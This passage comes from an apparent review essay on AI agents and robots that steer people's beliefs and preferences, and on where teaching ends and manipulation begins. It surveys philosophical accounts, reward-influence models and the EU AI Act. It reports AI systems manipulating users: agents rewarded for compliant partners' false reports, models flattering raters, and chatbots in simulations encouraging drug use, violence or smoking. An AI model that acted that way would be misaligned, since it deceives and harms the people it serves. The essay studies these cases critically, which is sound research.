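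It is unclear whether the supportive Alex caused the improvement. Teams that found Alex less helpful tended to improve more (r = .64), possibly because they bonded over putting up with a teammate that one student called an "annoying cheerleader". The evidence for an immediate shift in language is also weak, because the difference fell short of statistical significance. Every team had some version of Alex, so the study can't show how students would have written without it. The researchers also revised both versions after the first session and excluded the third session because of a technical fault.

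Students rated the agent, Alex, higher in sessions where it wrote more (p = .0005), and their earlier trust in AI didn't predict their ratings. A single rating may therefore mostly reflect how the agent behaved that day.

Few studies follow people for this long. Moghaddam and Alipour (2026), in *Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration*, reviewed 50 works on people and AI systems working together. They classed 23 as single-shot designs in which neither side adapts. Only 11 works observed more than one episode, and the person and the AI system adapted to each other in only seven. The review aimed to cover the range of methods, not every study, so these counts don't give exact proportions for the field.

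There is even less evidence about people who know that an agent is steering them. Losey and Sadigh studied actual steering but didn't ask about approval. Rosero and colleagues did ask, but their study involved no steering.

### A study that would measure all four

A robot arm that teaches people how it moves would suit such a study because researchers could measure both how much it steered people and what they learned. Participants would practise once a week for five weeks, half with an arm that exaggerates its lag to teach them and half with the same arm without the exaggeration. Within each half, the researchers would tell some people beforehand that the arm may exaggerate its movements to help them learn, and tell the others only at the end.

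People who get the message but use the ordinary arm are an important comparison. If many of them report that the arm changed how they moved, some reports of steering come from expecting to be steered.

The questions would start broad and become more specific. Participants would first say whether the way they moved the arm had changed, then why they thought it had changed, and finally what they thought the arm was trying to do. Since the questions could make people suspicious, half of each group would answer them only after the last session.

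Everyone would also take a test with the ordinary arm before the first session, after the last one and a month later. Mirsky and colleagues also recommend checking whether people keep their knowledge and skills after the assisted interaction ends. If the people who knew about the exaggeration learned as much as those who didn't, there would be no need to keep it secret.

In the debriefing, the researchers would show people a recording of their own practice with the exaggerations marked, and explain why the arm made them. They would then ask people whether they approved of the exaggerations and would have agreed to them beforehand. After revealing the test scores, they would ask about approval again, because people may excuse the exaggerations if their scores improved. Anyone who objected could withdraw their data.

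The study would have to be much larger than most studies of robots that steer people. It would need about 160 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 70% approval in one group and 55% in the other.

The researchers could then repeat the study with an arm that exaggerates its lag to make people do more of the work, as Losey and Sadigh's robot did by unbalancing the pole. If people approved of the teaching arm but not this one, they would care more about the purpose of the steering than about being steered. If they disapproved of both, even after learning that the first arm had taught them well, they would probably be objecting to being steered.

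## Where teaching ends and manipulation begins

Whether steering is teaching depends on its goal, and whether it is manipulation depends on its method, so the same steering could be both. Philosophers disagree about which methods count as manipulation. Asking people whether they approve can't settle whether an agent taught or manipulated them, because they may forgive a trick that turned out well or resent an honest lesson.

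### Three accounts of manipulation

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as hidden influence, meaning that the manipulator intentionally and covertly influences someone's decisions by exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. The influence is covert if the person isn't aware of it and couldn't easily discover it by trying to work out what affected their choice.

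Susser and colleagues argue that people can take account of an influence only if they notice it. Someone who hears an argument can weigh it, and someone under threat knows what is forcing them to act. A manipulator's influence goes unnoticed, so the manipulator partly makes the person's decision for them. Susser and colleagues therefore don't consider a nutrition label manipulative, but a cafeteria that puts healthy food at eye level plausibly is, because it relies on a bias that diners don't notice. They add that a large enough benefit may justify manipulation.

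AI researchers still use this definition. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) tests an interface that warns users about manipulation, which it defines as covert steering towards an objective that the user can't see.

The main problem with this definition is that some manipulation happens in the open. In *(Online) manipulation*, Klenk (2021) borrows an example from the philosopher Anne Barnhill. Janice plans a trip to New York, which her father thinks is too dangerous. He spends a weekend telling her that her parents will be sick with fear, and she feels so guilty that she cancels, even though she may know exactly what he is doing.

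Klenk also objects that the definition makes manipulation depend on how alert the victim is. Under the definition, if a car buyer sees through a salesman's appeal to their pride, the salesman has not manipulated them, even though he would have treated a less alert buyer the same way. Governments might then conclude that they should educate buyers and leave salesmen alone. Susser and colleagues could reply that manipulation depends on the attempt to be covert, which they do call central. But they also say that a manipulator succeeds only if the target remains unaware.

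Robert Noggle's 1996 paper, *Manipulative Actions*, describes belief, desire and emotion as three "levers" that a manipulator can operate. Each has an ideal. A belief should be true, for example, and an emotion should suit the situation. To manipulate someone is to try to move a lever away from its ideal. On this account, Shakespeare's Iago is a manipulator because he gives Othello false beliefs, unwarranted suspicions and irrational emotions. The account also explains what a lie has in common with a guilt trip that makes someone feel guiltier than they should.

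Philosophers who take this approach disagree about whose ideals count. In 1996, Noggle used the influencer's own view of what the person should believe or feel, while others prefer an objective standard. Suppose a robot with a faulty sensor steers an operator away from a tray that it wrongly registers as full. This is an honest mistake by the influencer's standard, but it could be manipulation by the objective one.

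Nagging and peer pressure are harder for Noggle to explain. His Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026), includes them among its problem cases. A teenager who nags a parent into buying a new phone may not have caused any false belief or misplaced emotion. Noggle argued in 2025 that pressure also works by causing a mistake, because the parent acts against their own better judgement. However, a parent could also sensibly decide that ending the nagging is worth the price of a phone.

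Klenk's own account concerns why the influencer chose the method. He calls an action manipulative if it aims at a particular result and the influencer disregards whether the method reveals any reasons for that result. In 2021 he called this influence "careless". *Rethinking Manipulation* (Klenk, 2024) calls it "indifferent" instead, because many manipulators plan carefully.

His best example, which comes from Moti Gorin, is a politician who gives voters rational arguments only because she thinks they will win her the election. The voters may end up with true beliefs and good reasons, but she would presumably drop the arguments as soon as something else worked better. The 2024 version also replaces the influencer's intention with the influence's function, so it can apply to software. The function of YouTube's "watch next" algorithm is to keep people watching, not to show them a reason to watch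 the videos it selects.

This account may cover too much. Klenk accepts that parents often manipulate young children, though his use of the word leaves open whether they act wrongly. A job applicant who dresses up for an interview would also seem to count as manipulative, unless they chose the suit to reveal a reason to hire them. Klenk acknowledges the risk of classing too many AI systems as manipulative.

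Robots trained by reward run this risk. LILI earned points for blocking shots, whether or not its moves gave its opponent a reason to aim elsewhere. On Klenk's account, nearly every agent trained only for results is manipulative when it steers people. Tian and colleagues' teaching arm is harder to classify, because its reward rises as the operator's internal model becomes more accurate. But the arm earns the same reward if its evidence is misleading, so it will show a false lag if that corrects the model sooner.

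Manipulation is not always wrong on balance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry gives the example of a woman who has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back. A friend who manipulates her into sticking to her decision seems to do the right thing, although helping her without manipulation would have been better. Susser and colleagues think manipulation's deepest harm is to people's autonomy. Klenk and Hancock (2019), in *Autonomy and online manipulation*, reply that someone can fall for manipulation and still be fully autonomous, so researchers have to test whether a technology reduces autonomy.

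### Incentives, intent, covertness and harm

Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, don't settle on one definition. They describe four features that definitions draw on, and ask how researchers could measure each in an AI system:

- **Incentives:** whether changing the person would raise the system's reward in training.
- **Intent:** whether the system acts on that incentive systematically and not by chance.
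- **Covertness:** how unaware the person is of the way the system is trying to change them.
- **Harm:** whether the person ends up worse off than they would otherwise have been.

Researchers can find a system's incentives by drawing a diagram with arrows from its actions, through the things those actions affect, to its reward. If a path runs through a person's beliefs, the system has an incentive to control those beliefs. For a car that merges firmly every morning, the path might run from the merge to another driver's expectations, then to the gap that driver leaves, then to the time the car saves.

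A system with an incentive to influence people may never learn to act on it, so the incentive alone doesn't prove manipulation. Manipulation can also arise without such an incentive, as when a language model imitates manipulative passages in its training data. Some systems are supposed to have the incentive. For example, a program that chooses the order of maths exercises would be useless if it didn't change what students believe.

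Intent is harder to establish. Carroll and colleagues say a system intends a behaviour if people can understand the system as planning or reasoning about how that behaviour affects some objective. One proposal they review, by Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, requires that the system performed the action, that it had an alternative, and that the action was at least as good as any other according to the system's own goals and model of the world.

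Researchers can check the last condition for Sadigh and colleagues' 2016 driving planner. The planner contains an explicit model of the driver, so they can see that it chose to merge because it predicted that the driver would brake. This is harder with LILI, because whatever its policy has learned about how one block affects the next shot is encoded in the network's weights.

Researchers can use a behavioural test without looking inside the system. They change how the system's actions affect the world and see whether its behaviour changes to match. For example, they could reverse the air hockey striker's rule, so that the robot has to block with the other side of its paddle to draw the more valuable shot. If the robot switched sides after more training, its influence on the striker was not accidental. But almost any reinforcement learner would pass this test, including one that has only learned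 to open a door and influences nobody.

Ignoring intent, on the other hand, seems too strict, because a robot trying random actions during training would count as manipulative if it once did something covert and harmful by chance. Carroll and colleagues also insist that designers remain responsible for making a system safe even if we attribute intent to it.

They think manipulation probably has to be covert. They argue that an influence someone knows about is persuasion if the person agrees to it and coercion if they don't. Janice's case doesn't fit this scheme well, because she can see what her father is doing and hasn't agreed to it, but she remains free to go to New York. It is also unclear whether a person has to be unaware of the influence itself or only of its aim.

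Measuring harm requires comparing what happened with what would have happened without the system. For a recommender, "without the system" might mean random posts, posts in date order, a competitor's recommender or no platform at all. Even with a baseline, someone has to decide whether a change is harmful, which is a political question if the change is in how people vote.

### Whose wants should count

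Some of the agents in this literature change what people want as well as what they believe. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, set out the problem this creates for any designer who wants an AI system to do what people want. They extend the Markov decision process by giving the person a changing "cognitive state", θ, which includes their preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each θ has its own way of scoring what the system does:

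reward = R_θ(state, action, next state)

The system's actions can change both the state and θ. Adding θ to the state, as Tian and colleagues do with a person's internal model, lets a planner predict how someone's wants will change, but it doesn't determine which of those wants the planner should serve. Carroll and colleagues call the problem "normatively ambiguous" if no policy is best by the standards of every θ the person might come to have.

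In the paper's main example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob starts as a sceptic, who scores each showing at −100. Seeing one turns him into a believer, who scores each showing at +100 but becomes a sceptic again if the system leaves him alone. Suppose that leaving him alone always scores 0 and that the system acts ten times. The table shows how it would treat Bob under each of the eight notions of alignment that the paper compares.

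| Notion | Whose scores count | What the system does | Main flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Bob's at each moment | Converts him, for −100 + 9 × 100 = 800 | Favours making people easier to please |
| Final reward | Bob's at the end | Converts him, for 10 × 100 = 1,000 | Ignores every earlier objection |
| Initial reward | Bob's at the start | Leaves him alone | Can lock people into their first preferences |
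| Natural shifts reward | Those Bob would have had without the system | Leaves him alone | Gives up on helping people improve beyond that |
| Constrained real-time reward | Bob's at each moment, but the system may not alter how he changes | Leaves him alone | Often allows little except inaction |
| Myopic reward | Bob's now, for the next step only | Leaves him alone | Misses long-term costs and benefits |
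| Privileged reward | Those of whichever Bob the designer considers right | Depends on the designer | Someone has to choose |
| ParetoUD | Every possible Bob's; none may do worse than without the system | Leaves him alone | Often allows only inaction |

Recommenders that maximise engagement over time come closest to real-time reward. Training language models on human ratings resembles final reward, because people rate a reply after reading it, and by then it may have flattered or misled them.

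Under five of the notions, the system would leave Bob alone, which seems right, but these notions fail in other cases. If Bob already believed in conspiracy theories, a system that served what he initially wanted would keep showing them to him, and would convert him again if he ever began to doubt them.

Serving people's initial wants can also change those wants. The paper adapts a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. An assistant that serves this ambition will push him to write, but he will hate being a poet once he becomes one. Natural shifts reward can fail in the same way, because Derek would have kept his ambition without the assistant. Myopic reward fails with clickbait, which pleases users now but makes them trust the system less later.

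Constrained real-time reward and ParetoUD avoid these failures by heavily restricting what an agent may do. Under constrained real-time reward, a tutor could not change how a student's beliefs develop, so it could not teach. ParetoUD allows influence only if every possible version of the person would be at least as well off by their own standards. If one possible version of a student would always rather play football, that could be enough to rule out a lesson.

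The mathematics can't identify good influence by itself. Suppose the system gives a child piano lessons instead of showing Bob conspiracy theories. The child hates the lessons at first but comes to love them, and the scores are the same as Bob's. Many people would now approve of the change. Carroll and colleagues make the general point that changing the story can reverse people's judgement of the influence while leaving the formal problem the same. They conclude that designers must either be very cautious or make difficult moral judgements about which influence is acceptable.

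The 2024 paper cites both LILI and Hong and colleagues' cooking agent as work on beneficial influence where the best outcome isn't in dispute. That description fits the cooking agent if both players care only about the score. It fits LILI less well, because LILI maximises the robot's reward without accounting for what its partner wants.

The formal model also cannot directly express whether Bob wants to become a different person. The 2023 paper on the features of manipulation suggests asking people about this. A social network could ask users how much time they want to spend on it next month, and later ask whether they approve of how they have changed. But if the earlier and later answers conflict, the designer still has to decide which to act on.

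### Comparing the cases

The table compares the nine cases on five questions. Most of the answers about disclosure are inferences, because few of these studies told people what the agent was trying to do.

| Case | Whose reward does it serve? | Do the learner's beliefs end up truer? | Does skill survive without the agent? | Can people find out its aim? | Would disclosure defeat the effect? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
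| Cars that plan on drivers yielding | The car's | Yes, as drivers learn to predict the car | No skill taught | Probably, with experience | Yes, if drivers learn that the car backs off |
| LILI and RILI | The robot's | Unknown | No skill taught | Untested | Depends on whether the partner also gains |
| Robots that stay hard to predict | The robot's | No; the robot gains from doubt | No skill taught | With difficulty | Probably, if the robot always backs off |
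| Cooking agent | The team's | No; the bonus stays secret | Untested | Only by guessing | No; it would probably help |
| Teaching robot arm | The learner's, as its designers see it | Probably | Untested | Untested | Untested |
| Planned practice | The learner's | Yes, for most learners | Yes, in the short term | Yes | No |
| Extortion in repeated games | The extortioner's | Yes, about which moves pay | No skill taught | Yes, over enough rounds | Not if the opponent only wants points |
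| Adversaries in choice tasks | The researchers' | No; equal options look unequal | No skill taught | With difficulty | Probably |
| Agents that gain from compliant partners | The agent's | No, if false reports earn approval | No skill taught | Rarely | Yes, for false reports |

Planned practice is the only case where every question has a favourable answer. Its designers could tell a student exactly why they chose each drill, and the drill would work just as well.

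A useful test for designers is whether a method would still work if they disclosed it, because a method that would doesn't need to be secret. But this test doesn't define manipulation, since manipulation can also work in the open. Extortion can work on an opponent who fully understands it, and Janice might cancel her trip even if her father admitted what he was doing.

### Four hard cases

The first hard case is the robot arm that exaggerates its lag to teach people about it. A paternalist, who thinks steering people for their own good can be right, would point out that in the earlier worked example, one exaggeration brought the learner closer to the truth than honesty did. On Noggle's account this isn't manipulation, because the robot moves the learner's belief towards its ideal.

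A critic would reply that the learner also comes to believe, falsely, that the arm moved that way by itself. Anyone who found this out might start to doubt genuine movements too. The objection would be much weaker if learners had agreed in advance to some exaggeration.

Çelikok and colleagues measure manipulation as the distance between what people conclude with a teacher and what they conclude alone. A learner who would have reached the truth anyway has a manipulation level of 0, but the threshold learner in the worked example, who got stuck without the exaggeration, has a level of 0.96 − 0.51 = 0.45. This result is odd because it treats the learner who needed the most help as the one the robot manipulated.

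Tian and colleagues also simulated a robot that "knows best" which tray an operator should use. The robot's push gave the operator no information about which trays had room, so on Klenk's account it was manipulation even if the robot was right about the tray. A paternalist would say that the operator will be grateful once they discover that their first choice was full.

The critic can also suggest something better, such as a light above the full tray. The operator would then know the actual reason and could still choose that tray if they had a good reason to. The paternalist's case is strongest when there is no time to explain, for example when the arm is about to hit someone.

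In the shared kitchen, successful steering raised both the person's score and the agent's. The paternalist could add that a plate on the counter changed the person's situation and left their mind alone. Some philosophers consider this distinction important. Claudia Mills, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, reserves "manipulation" for certain attempts to change how a choice looks to the person making it.

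The critic might accept the plate but not the blocking, which resembles coercion, and would also object to the secret bonus. The researchers needed secrecy for their experiment, but in a real kitchen the benefit to the team can't justify steering people secretly when an explanation would work as well.

The paternalist would defend cars that stay hard to predict by appealing to the interests of everyone else on the road, since drivers who bully a car also delay its passengers and the traffic behind. Keeping drivers unsure might prevent this without telling them anything false. People accept misdirection in games and sport, and the encyclopedia entry suggests it may not be wrong there at all.

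The critic would answer that players, unlike commuters, have agreed to a game. The car in Sagheb and colleagues' study also benefited whenever the driver slowed down, so the study can't show that unpredictability makes traffic more orderly for everyone.

A public announcement would help separate the two positions. Suppose a city told drivers that its driverless cars would sometimes refuse to give way. If the cars really did refuse, the warning might strengthen the effect, as it might with random ticket inspections on a train. If the cars always backed off in the end, an honest announcement would have to say so, and drivers could then ignore them. The paternalist therefore needs cars that impose a real but safe consequence on drivers who push ahead, such as the delay that Cooper and colleagues tested. The city could publish that rule, and the cars would have little need to be unpredictable.

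### What the EU's AI Act forbids

Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act has applied since February 2025. It bans companies and others from selling, supplying or using an AI system if all of these conditions hold:

- The system uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
- The aim or effect is to materially distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
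- As a result, they make a decision that they would not otherwise have made.
- This causes significant harm to them or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

The word "purposefully" raises the problem of intent again. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023), published while the Act was still a draft, recommended interpreting it through incentives, intent and covertness. It also warned against tying manipulation too closely to covertness, which is a good indicator on average but sometimes fails.

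Under the final Act, the ban can apply even if the provider doesn't intend the harm. The European Commission's guidelines of February 2025 add that it can cover systems that learn manipulative techniques without anyone intending it, but that it doesn't cover lawful persuasion. The guidelines are not binding, so the courts will ultimately decide what the ban covers.

The Act exempts systems built solely for scientific research, so the ban would matter only for commercial versions of these agents. If a company sold Tian and colleagues' teaching arm, a regulator might call its exaggerated movements deceptive. The ban's other conditions would be much harder to meet, because the operator is learning to steer rather than making a decision that the arm has impaired, and significant harm is unlikely unless a false belief about the arm leads to an accident. So the ban would probably not apply, even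 if the company never told operators about the exaggeration.

A chatbot like the one in Williams and colleagues' simulations would be at much greater risk of falling under the ban. In the therapy scenario, it picked out susceptible users and encouraged drug use or violence, so a regulator could easily argue that significant harm was likely. It would be harder to show that these users would otherwise have decided differently, since they already approved of such encouragement. The smoking scenario fits the ban better, because the chatbot impaired users' ability to make an informed decision by leaving out the risks, and they became much more likely to smoke.
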